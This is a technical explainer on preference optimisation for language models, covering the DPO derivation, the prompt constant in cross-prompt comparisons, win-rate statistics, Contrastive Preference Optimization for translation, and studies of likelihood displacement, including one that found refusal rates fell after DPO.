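# Relative and contrastive preference optimisation: training language models by comparing answers to the same and to different prompts

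## How a model learns from a pair of answers, and why the prompt matters

Preference optimisation is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding tools. It usually follows pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text from a very large collection, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate examples of good answers. In preference optimisation, the model learns from judgements that one answer is better than another. These judgements may come from people, though most of the popular datasets now take them from another language model. A person who could not write an expert answer can often still pick the better of two, and a comparison gives the model an answer to avoid as well as one to copy.

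The model trains on preference pairs, each consisting of one answer marked "chosen" and one marked "rejected". The prompt is the input that the model answers, including any image or document that comes with it. Most training objectives compare two answers to the same prompt. Other methods compare answers to different questions, use a bad answer from elsewhere in the dataset, or keep the answer and change the question. Whether such comparisons are sound depends largely on a quantity that cancels out in the standard derivation, so the derivation is worth following step by step.

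### Scores and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair records which answer won and nothing else. Learning from it takes an assumption about how the quality of answers produces the choices that judges make. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Each answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), its reward, and the probability that a judge prefers the first answer to the second is

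P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)) = σ(r1 − r2)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 0.5 gives 62 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that only differences count here: adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability where it was. The model is an approximation. It cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance.

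Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, by finding the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. They then let the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to raise the scores, traditionally with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

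### From the objective to the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the same goal as RLHF. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The goal is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over answers that the trained model generates. This logarithm is called the log-ratio of an answer. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. The constant β (beta) controls how strongly the objective penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. Without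 such a penalty, the model could start producing text for which the reward scores are unreliable, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the trained model's own answers, so they fit under one average, and dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of

log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β

Now multiply every reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), which shifts weight towards answers with high rewards. The products no longer sum to one. Their sum is

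Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing by it restores a proper distribution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π_opt, the quantity to minimise is KL(π, π_opt) − log Z(x). The term log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best model is π_opt.

As a recipe this is of little use, because the sum in Z(x) runs over every possible answer to the prompt and even an estimate is expensive. Rafailov and colleagues got round the sum by solving the formula for the reward instead:

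r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward of an answer is β times its log-ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Z(x) is the prompt constant. Two answers to one prompt share it, and the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other, so it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Putting the model in training in the place of π_opt, and asking it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r:

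loss = −log σ( β × log-ratio of y_c − β × log-ratio of y_r )

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. DPO thus treats β times an answer's log-ratio as that answer's score, called its implicit reward. The margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score.

The gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model's parameters, shows what the loss does with a pair:

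gradient = −β × σ(−margin) × [ ∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x) ]

A training step moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor σ(−margin) is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the model orders the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

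DPO dates from 2023 and was first tested on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It spread quickly, and Meta used it for Llama 3 Instruct and the Allen Institute for AI for its Tülu models. Lambert, writing in September 2026, reports that reinforcement learning did slightly better than DPO and its variants in several controlled comparisons, but that developers still use DPO widely because it is simple and lets them try out data quickly. He also holds that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice among DPO-like losses, which is a reason for caution when a new loss comes with a gain of a few points.

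### One pair, worked through

Suppose β = 0.1 and, during training, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the margin is 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.47. At the start of training, the model and the reference were identical, so both log-ratios were zero and the loss was log 2, about 0.69. The model has made some progress on this pair, so the weight on its next update has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38.

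The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as likely. The average change per token is much smaller, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). In a 200-token answer, a log-ratio of +2 means that the average token became about 1 percent more likely.

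If the log-ratios are instead −4 and −9, the gap is again 5 and the margin again 0.5, so the loss and the weight on the update are the same as before. Yet the chosen answer has dropped to less than 2 percent of its original probability, and the rejected answer to about one eight-thousandth. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so a model can lower it by making the chosen answer more likely, or by making both answers less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. In real DPO runs, the chosen answer's probability often does fall. The probability that both answers lose goes to other answers, and the pair doesn't determine which. It may go to better answers, or to worse ones that appear nowhere in the training data.

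Preference pairs for the same prompt also leave the rewards partly undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function f(x) of the prompt. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a tax law prompt and subtracting 3 from the reward of every answer to a cookery prompt doesn't change the probability of any same-prompt preference. Ordinary preference pairs therefore cannot show, however many there are, whether a given answer about tax law is better than a given answer about cookery. This is harmless for ordinary DPO, because the best model for the objective also stays the same.

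### Two prompts, two constants

The Bradley-Terry model applies to any two items with scores, and nothing in it requires a shared prompt. Suppose that a judge, or a rule for building training data, declares answer y1 to prompt x1 better than answer y2 to prompt x2. Substituting the formula for the reward on both sides gives

correct margin = β × (log-ratio of y1 given x1 − log-ratio of y2 given x2) + β × (log Z(x1) − log Z(x2))

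A DPO-style loss computes the first part. The second part is zero when x1 and x2 are the same prompt. If the prompts differ, it is zero only if the two constants happen to be equal.

A loss that drops the second part leaves out β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers. This term therefore lies between the reference model's average reward on the prompt and the reward of the best answer it could give, and is nearer the best answer when β is small. Rafailov and colleagues interpret it as the reference model's "soft value function", roughly a measure of how well that model can do on the prompt. The implicit reward is the true reward minus this term, so comparing implicit rewards across two prompts compares how far each answer improves on what the reference model does with that answer's prompt, rather than the absolute quality of the answers.

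The difference can be large enough to reverse which answer is judged better. In the following invented example, an easy prompt and a hard prompt each have one better answer and one worthless answer with reward 0. Again β = 0.1, and the implicit rewards are those of the ideal model π_opt.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True reward of the better answer | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Reference model's probability of the better answer | 0.90 | 0.01 |
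| β log Z(x) | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Implicit reward of the better answer | 0.01 | 0.44 |

The answer to the easy prompt has a true reward 0.40 higher than the answer to the hard prompt, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it about a 60 percent chance of being preferred. Its implicit reward is 0.43 lower, which reduces that chance to 39 percent. Adding the difference between the two prompts' constants, 0.83, restores the margin of 0.40. The reference model already handled the easy prompt well, so the good answer to it gets almost no implicit reward, but the mediocre answer to the hard prompt gets a good deal of it because the reference model would hardly ever have produced that answer.

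Training on such a pair without the constants causes another problem. Z(x) depends on the reward and the reference model, not on the model being trained, so leaving it out keeps the direction of each update but changes its weight and the point at which the updates stop. In the invented case, a loss that matches the judge's 60 percent from log-ratios alone needs a gap of 4 between them. The easy answer can contribute only about 0.1, because its probability can rise at most from 0.90 to 1. The better answer to the hard prompt would therefore need a log-ratio of about −3.9, which would lower its probability from 0.01 to 0.0002. A useful answer to a hard question would become fifty times less likely because it was compared with a good answer to an easy one. Ordinary pairs on the hard prompt would push that probability back up, so training on a real dataset would lead to some compromise between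 the two.

Dropping the constants is justified if reward is defined so that Z(x) equals 1 on every prompt. Adding f(x) to every reward for a prompt raises β log Z(x) by exactly f(x), so one of the equivalent reward functions always meets this condition, and it is DPO's implicit reward. But choosing this function as the definition of reward is arbitrary. It is convenient for comparing answers to the same prompt, and a judge who compares answers to different questions has no reason to adopt it. Developers of RLHF systems can also choose among equivalent reward functions, and they do so in their own ways, for example by shifting the rewards so that they average zero on each prompt.

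The effect of omitting the constant depends on how different the prompts are. Two phrasings of the same question should have nearly the same constant, so the error is small. An arithmetic problem and a request for a sonnet may have very different constants, and the error could then be large. This gives some support to weighting cross-prompt pairs by the similarity of their prompts, as Relative Preference Optimization does.

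### Four kinds of comparison

Training methods that learn from comparisons combine prompts and answers in four ways. Whether the constant cancels depends on the prompt under which the loss evaluates each answer, not on where the answer came from.

| Comparison | Preferred side | Other side | Prompt constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers to one prompt | Prompt 1 with answer A | Prompt 1 with answer B | Cancels |
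| Cross-prompt comparison | Prompt 1 with its own answer | Prompt 2 with its own answer | Remains in general |
| Borrowed negative | Prompt 1 with its own answer | Prompt 1 with an answer written for prompt 2 | Cancels |
| Prompt swap | Prompt 1 with answer A | Prompt 2 with answer A | Remains in general |

A rejected answer borrowed from another prompt still gives a comparison under a single prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for the boiling point of ethanol, and the rejected answer is a paragraph on the causes of the First World War, taken from another entry in the dataset. The loss uses the probability of each text as an answer to the ethanol question. Both scores therefore contain the same Z(x), which cancels, and the derivation of DPO holds unchanged. Any weakness of the method must have another source, most obviously that a model can learn little from rejecting an answer so plainly off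 the subject.

In a prompt swap, the constants need not cancel, even though both sides contain the same answer word for word. For example, a model can be trained to give the answer "Red" to the question "What colour is the bus?" a higher score with a photograph of a red bus than with one of a blue bus. This is sensible to teach, since a model that ignored the image would score both alike. But the photograph is part of the prompt, so each side has its own constant, Z. If the replacement photograph were so blurred that every answer to it earned a low reward, its Z would be smaller and the correct margin would be larger than the computed one. The loss would then keep pushing the two scores apart more strongly than it should under the Bradley-Terry model.

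A method can still train a model to do something useful when a constant remains, even if its loss is not the exact likelihood of anybody's preferences. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does. However, the method loses the derivation's guarantee that a perfect fit to the preferences yields the best model for the original objective.

### Win rates and their sampling error

Experiments in this field mostly report a win rate, which is the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer. The judge is usually another language model, because human judgements are slow and expensive. Win rates from different papers are rarely comparable because the baseline varies. It may be text written by people, an earlier version of the same model, or the output of a rival model.

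In their main summarisation experiment, which is typical, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise posts from the forum Reddit. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare the results with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61 percent of the comparisons and PPO about 57 percent, each at its best setting.

Test prompts are a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. If the true win rate is p and the n judgements are independent, the standard error of the measured rate is

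standard error = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

and the true rate will lie within two standard errors of the measured one about 95 times in 100. Near 50 percent, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5 percentage points, 800 prompts give 1.8, and getting down to 1 point takes 2,500. Comparing two methods adds their errors together in quadrature. For a gap like that between 61 and 57 percent to amount to two standard errors, each method would need about 1,200 prompts if the two sets of judgements were independent. When both methods answer the same prompts, some of the variation is common to both, and fewer may suffice.

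Rafailov and colleagues also asked people to compare summaries. The raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58 percent of 272 comparisons. The standard error is 3 points, so a range of two standard errors either side runs from 52 to 64 percent. DPO's lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The range is also slightly too narrow, because several people rated the same summaries and their judgments were not fully independent.

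The same comparison has another source of error, the wording of the judge's instructions, which more prompts would not reduce. When the researchers asked GPT-4 only which summary covered the important points better, it preferred DPO's in 47 percent of cases. When they also asked which was more concise, the figure rose to 54 percent. They used the second wording for their main results because it came closer to the human verdicts. With the first, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. With the second, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 67 percent of individual comparisons, about as often as the raters agreed with one another (65 percent). This supports using GPT-4 as a judge, but it also shows that the task is hard to judge reliably, since people disagree in about one case in three when the summaries are of similar quality.

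The formula also doesn't cover the variation between runs. A model that samples its answers at random will answer the same prompts differently each time. Lambert gives figures from the Olmo 3 team, who ran their tests three times on each of 14 models. On AlpacaEval 3, which uses a model as judge, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 between runs. Training the same model again with another random seed adds further variation, which is harder to measure because each repetition requires a full training run. A lead of two or three points from a single training run and a few hundred prompts is weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

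### A warning about names

Different methods in this literature share abbreviations, so the loss function is a safer guide to a method than its initials. RPO here always means Relative Preference Optimization, a method from 2024 that compares answers across prompts. Elsewhere it can also mean Reward-aware Preference Optimization, which NVIDIA used for its Nemotron-4 340B models, or Regularized Preference Optimization, which adds an imitation term to the DPO loss. CPO here always means Contrastive Preference Optimization, also from 2024. Elsewhere it can also mean Controllable Preference Optimization, which trains a model to follow stated priorities among several goals, or Chain of Preference Optimization, which builds its pairs from steps of reasoning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO both for a reinforcement learning algorithm and for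 a variant of DPO that minimises the loss of the worst-served group of people.

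## Two answers to one prompt: Contrastive Preference Optimization and the problem of falling probabilities

Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) removes the reference model from the DPO loss and adds a term that rewards the model for making the chosen answer more likely. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed it for machine translation, with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Both answers in a pair still belong to one prompt, so the prompt constant cancels as it does in DPO. The added term is relevant to another problem, which affects DPO and many related methods. A loss that depends only on the gap between two answers does not determine how likely either will be after training.

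### Why imitating reference translations was not enough

The starting point was ALMA, a translation model that Xu and others had developed from Meta's LLaMA-2 the year before. In its last stage of training, ALMA had learned to imitate reference translations, which are written by people. Xu and colleagues saw two limits to this. A model that copies references can only be as good as they are, and the training included no examples of what to avoid, such as a fluent translation that leaves out a phrase.

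To see how good the references were, they had ALMA and OpenAI's GPT-4 translate the sentences in FLORES-200, which has 2,009 human-written sentence pairs for each translation direction. Two scoring models of about 10 billion parameters each, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, then rated the references and the two systems' translations. These models need only the source sentence and the translation, so they can rate a reference like any other text. For translations into English, KIWI-XXL rated ALMA's version above the reference in 73 percent of cases and GPT-4's in 79 percent. With XCOMET, the figures were 60 and 54 percent. The two systems beat the references less often in translations out of English, in 35 to 49 percent of cases.

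The preference pairs came from the same material. Each source sentence had three translations: the reference, GPT-4's and ALMA's. The researchers averaged the two evaluation models' scores for each translation, marked the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest as rejected, and discarded the middle one. Rejected translations were therefore often good ones with a small flaw. Ten directions (English to and from German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian) gave about 20,000 pairs. Adding about 2,000 human-labelled pairs made little difference to the results.

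### The loss and its added term

DPO measures both answers against the reference model. If that model considered every text equally likely, the loss would subtract the same amount from both scores, and the two subtractions would cancel. CPO assumes such a uniform reference model:

loss = −log σ( β log π(y_c|x) − β log π(y_r|x) ) − log π(y_c|x)

The first term is DPO without the reference model. This saves memory and time, since DPO has to store two models and run both on every answer. It also means the model's original preferences affect the comparison. If the model starts with a log-probability of −40 for the chosen translation and −30 for the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the margin starts at −1 instead of 0, and the weight on the first update is 0.73 instead of 0.5.

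Xu and colleagues justify the substitution with a theorem that CPO's first term is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the DPO loss with an ideal reference model, one that always produces the chosen translation. But such a model gives the chosen translation a probability of 1 and the rejected one a probability of 0, which makes the constant infinite. In the limit, the theorem reduces to the inequality log(1 + e^(−m)) ≥ −m, where m is the margin, and this holds for any number m. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect that CPO and ordinary DPO would train similar models, and the case for CPO has to rest on its experimental results.

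The second term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer. The researchers derive it from a requirement that the trained model stay close to the distribution of chosen translations. They express this requirement as a KL divergence, which reduces to −log π(y_c|x) if the ideal model again gives the chosen translation a probability of 1. They give the term a weight of 1, which makes it much stronger than the comparison term. At a margin of zero and with β = 0.1, the first term has a gradient of magnitude 0.05 on each answer's log-probability, raising the chosen answer's and lowering the rejected answer's. The second term raises the chosen answer's log-probability with a gradient of magnitude 1, so the loss mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, with a small correction away from the rejected one.

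### What CPO achieved in 2024

Xu and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter ALMA for one pass over the data, updating only 12 million added parameters. They tested it on sentences from the 2021 and 2022 editions of WMT, an annual translation competition. The scores below are averages over five languages.

| Model | Out of English: KIWI-XXL | Out of English: XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET |
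|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA before preference training | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Imitation of the chosen translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |
| WMT winners | 84.81 | 93.78 | 81.19 | 87.13 |

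When translating out of English, ALMA trained with CPO scored above both GPT-4 and the competition winners of the time. The researchers estimate that human judges would confirm a difference of 1.24 points on either scale about 80 percent of the time, and the gains over the original ALMA exceed that threshold on both scales. The results are less clear for translation into English. Plain imitation of the chosen translations accounts for much of the improvement on XCOMET, and CPO's further lead of 0.4 to 0.7 points is below the threshold.

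The table also shows that the comparison needed the likelihood term. DPO alone made the model slightly worse, and so did imitation alone in translations out of English. Combining the two produced most of CPO's gain out of English and nearly all of its gain into English. Removing the reference model saved computation and may have helped a little, but it mattered less than this combination.

The experiment used the same models to pick the training pairs and grade the results, which is a weakness. When Xu and colleagues picked the pairs with only one of the two scorers, they found similar gains on the other. BLEURT, a metric from a different family, also rose by about one point. BLEU, an older measure of word overlap with the reference, fell from 31.9 to 27.0 for translation out of English, which the researchers attributed to BLEU being unsuitable for strong systems. Four bilingual speakers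 also rated English translations of 400 Chinese sentences, 100 each. They preferred the CPO model's version in 37.5 percent of cases and the original ALMA's in 22.2 percent, with ties in the rest. This is good evidence that CPO improved on ALMA, but it doesn't show that people prefer CPO's translations to those from imitation or DPO, because the raters saw no translations from those models.

The quality of the rejected translations mattered too. When the researchers replaced them with copies of the chosen translations in which words had been randomly deleted and swapped, the KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English dropped from 85.7 to 83.1. Researchers have since applied CPO to other tasks. *InPars+* (2025), for example, uses it in work on synthetic training data for search systems.

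### How a growing margin can lower both answers

DPO's gradient may explain why it failed on data from which CPO learned well. The gradient gives equal weight to raising the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one. If training could adjust the two separately, the chosen answer would always become more likely. But the model computes both from the same parameters, so a change that makes the rejected answer less likely can also make the chosen one less likely.

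A model with only three possible answers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose it places "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1 on a scale of agreement. The model's internal state is a single number h, and an answer's score before normalisation is h times its position on the scale, plus a fixed amount. Training can change only h. The pair marks "No" as chosen and "Never" as rejected.

Increasing h widens the gap between "No" and "Never", because "No" is higher on the scale. Each unit increase in h lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

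| | Start | h raised by 1 | h raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 5% | 29% | 76% |
| Probability of "No" (chosen) | 85% | 68% | 24% |
| Probability of "Never" (rejected) | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Log-ratio of "No" | 0 | −0.23 | −1.28 |
| Log-ratio of "Never" | 0 | −1.23 | −3.28 |
| DPO loss with β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.644 | 0.598 |

The loss falls at every step, yet the model ends up answering "Yes", the opposite of the preferred answer, "No". Training on this pair alone pushes the model in the direction that leads from "Never" to "No", and "Yes" lies further in that direction.

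Adding −log π("No") to the loss stops the probability of "No" from falling. Training then converges almost immediately, with "Yes" at 6.7 percent, "No" at 84.7 and "Never" at 8.6. But in so small a model, the added term also means that the preference is hardly learned. A real network's parameters can change in many more directions, so training can often lower the probability of the rejected answer without lowering that of the chosen one.

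### Experiments on likelihood displacement

Real language models behave much like the invented three-answer model. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answers' probability while the preference loss improves. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

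Earlier researchers had blamed the fall on limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, long answers, or the fine-tuning that comes before preference training. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications. They used prompts that state an opinion and ask whether the model agrees, trained on one prompt at a time, and made the chosen and rejected answers single tokens. The probability of the chosen token still fell in every setting, by 21 to 96 percentage points at its lowest. In OLMo-1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, training to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85 percent to 1 percent, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 98 percent to 39 percent, while "No" and "Never" became more likely. The fall also occurred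 without prior fine-tuning.

Their theory generalises the scale of agreement in the example above. A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and compares it with a stored vector for each token to calculate how likely that token is to come next. In the single-token case, the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point in the same direction as the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

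For longer answers, the hidden embeddings along the way matter as well. Razin and colleagues condense the result into a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S_c be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen answer, and S_r the corresponding sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = S_c · S_r − S_c · S_c

where the dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall.

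They tested this prediction on UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, by picking subsets of 512 pairs at five levels of the score and training a separate model on each. The change in the chosen answers' probability was lower at each higher level of the score, going from a gain at the lowest scores to a loss at the highest. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits between the two answers and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict the fall.

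In one experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. The model wrote two answers to each request, a classifier marked refusals as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. Since the model already refused most of the time, over 70 percent of the pairs consisted of two refusals, one chosen and one rejected. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests had fallen from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. For Google's Gemma-2B-IT, it had fallen from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. The rates fell similarly on held-out requests. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusals had made refusals in general less likely and answers that comply more likely.

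Two good translations of the same sentence make a similar sort of pair. This may be why DPO did badly on the translation data, though neither team measured CHES scores on that data.

### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied the same phenomenon by analysing how one training step on one example changes the model's predictions on another. To a first approximation, the change is a product of three factors: the direction in which the loss pushes the scores, how similar the two examples are to the network, and how normalisation turns scores into probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, learning one answer also makes similar answers more likely, much as a network that learns to recognise a handwritten 4 becomes slightly more likely to classify a 9 as a 4. DPO also pushes down the rejected answer, and when Ren and Sutherland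 tracked the chosen answers, the rejected answers and various similar texts during DPO, none of them became more likely.

They trace this to what they call the squeezing effect. Suppose the next word can be one of four, with probabilities of 80, 10, 8 and 2 percent, and a training step pushes down only the last. The gradient lowers that word's score and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely word's score rises by far the most. After a step of size 1 and normalisation, the probabilities are about 90, 5.6, 4.4 and 0.4 percent. The most likely word gains nearly 10 points. Less than 2 of these come from the rejected word, and about 8 come from the two middle words, which the step did not target.

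The lost probability therefore goes largely to whatever was already most likely. The effect is stronger when the distribution is more concentrated, as it usually is after pretraining, and when the rejected word was already less likely. This predicts more trouble with answers written by people or other models, which the trained model would seldom have produced, than with answers it wrote itself. It also fits reports that the fall is worse after longer supervised fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

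The squeezing effect and the geometry of embeddings explain the fall in slightly different ways. When each answer is a single token, the upward push on the chosen token cancels the terms that cause squeezing. The chosen token's probability would then have to rise if each token's score could move freely, so shared embeddings are needed to explain why it fell in the one-token experiments. In longer answers, the upward and downward pushes act in different contexts after the first word that differs, so squeezing can add to the fall. The two explanations also differ on which tokens gain probability. With squeezing, the gain goes to the token that is already most likely. With embedding geometry, it goes to any token that lies in the right direction, which can be one the model previously gave very little probability.

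Later researchers have proposed further causes and remedies. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that take images as well as text, attributes the problem to rejected answers that are already easy for the model to rule out. DPO is supposed to reduce its updates on such pairs, but the reduction is often too weak, leaving a large and noisy downward push. The paper attributes the fault to the failure to control this push, rather than to preference optimisation itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that downward pushes enlarge errors fastest in directions where the loss curves most steeply, and proposes a training procedure that penalises such curvature.

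### Restoring the part of the loss that fixes absolute probabilities

Guo and colleagues, in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025), located the problem in the loss itself. The DPO loss on a pair with margin m splits exactly into two parts and a constant:

−log σ(m) = −m/2 + log cosh(m/2) + log 2

The first part, which they call the optimiser, falls steadily as the chosen answer's implicit reward rises and the rejected answer's drops. The second, the regulariser, is zero when the two rewards are equal and grows as they move apart, regardless of which answer was chosen. It equals the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(m), so it measures how far the model has moved from indifference between the two answers. For the margin of 0.5 in the previous section's worked pair, the parts are −0.25, 0.031 and 0.693, which add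 up to the loss of 0.47.

In principle, the regulariser should cover all pairs of answers the model could give, including unlabelled ones. Ordinary DPO evaluates it only on the pairs in the dataset. Guo and colleagues argue that this shortcut is the underlying cause of the problem, because no term then compares a labelled answer with the model's other possible answers. The probabilities of both labelled answers can therefore fall together without increasing the loss. They call this likelihood underdetermination, meaning that the data fix the gap between the answers but not their absolute probabilities.

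Running through all possible answers would take far too much computation, so Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) treats all unlabelled answers as one, the "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled answers, which takes almost no computation. The regulariser then compares each labelled answer with the hyper response as well as with the other labelled answers. For pairwise data, one version of PRO amounts to DPO with extra, invented comparisons in which a labelled answer and the hyper response are equally good.

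In the previous section's worked pair, log-ratios of +2 and −3 had the same DPO loss as log-ratios of −4 and −9. Any single answer of a few hundred tokens has a tiny probability, so the remainder has a probability close to 1 under both the trained and the reference model, and its implicit reward is close to 0. With β = 0.1, comparing the labelled answers with the remainder gives penalties that total 0.016 in the first case and 0.118 in the second, about seven times as much. The loss is now lower in the first case, where the chosen answer became more probable.

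This remedy is incomplete because the loss does not distinguish between answers within the remainder. Guo and colleagues consider this acceptable, because the remainder's total probability is fixed at the optimum and nearly all the answers in it begin with tiny probabilities. But the remainder already holds almost all the probability, so even with the total fixed, one bad answer could become much more likely at the expense of the others. In the refusal experiment, for instance, the answers that complied could have become more likely in this way. PRO would have resisted the fall in the probabilities of the labelled refusals, and so might have prevented the shift indirectly, but nobody appears to have tested it on that problem.

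Their experiments used two models of about 7 billion parameters. They first trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. During DPO the model's answers became much longer and its win rate fell substantially, while PRO kept both steady and made the chosen answers more likely. The researchers read the growing length as a sign of underdetermination. But Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) also more than doubled the length of answers, from 114 to 236, even though it does not compare pairs and they expected it to be free of the problem.

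In the second experiment, they trained a version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and took each method's best result over a range of values of β. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, the pairwise version of PRO scored 20.2 percent and DPO 18.4 percent after a correction for length. Without the correction, they scored 19.6 and 19.8. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about format, PRO scored 29.0 and DPO 19.2. Chance could explain PRO's lead on AlpacaEval 2, which has roughly 800 prompts. The lead on IFEval is harder to attribute to chance, although picking the best β for each method inflates every method's scores.

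### Two remedies and the case for leaving the fall alone

CPO's likelihood term and PRO's regulariser both penalise a fall in the chosen answer's probability. The likelihood term pushes that probability towards 1, wherever it started and however good the answer is. This suits data such as the translation pairs, in which the chosen answer was the best of three, but if the chosen answers are mediocre, the model learns to write mediocre answers. PRO keeps every labelled answer's probability near its value under the reference model and lets the comparison between answers move it from there. It therefore still needs the reference model that CPO removed, and it helps less if that model was poor. Guo and colleagues did not include DPO with a likelihood term in their main comparison, so it is still unclear which approach works better.

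On the refusal data, Razin and colleagues compared the likelihood term with a third remedy, dropping the pairs that cause the damage. Adding the term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals. Training only on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate further, but keeping more than about 15 percent of the data made refusal rates fall again. Using answers from a variety of other models, with human labels, also avoided the problem. Discarding most of a dataset is easier to accept for a narrow goal like refusal than for general training, where two similar answers may differ in exactly the way that matters.

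A fall in the preferred answer's probability is sometimes harmless. In the one-token experiments, training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 99 percent to 3 percent, but the tokens that gained probability were "yes" and versions of "Yes" and "yes" with a space in front, which mean the same to a reader. Razin and colleagues also point out that DPO has improved many models at following instructions, although displacement is common, and infer that displacement is probably often benign there. This evidence is indirect because they did not track where the probability went in those models, and they describe the question as open.

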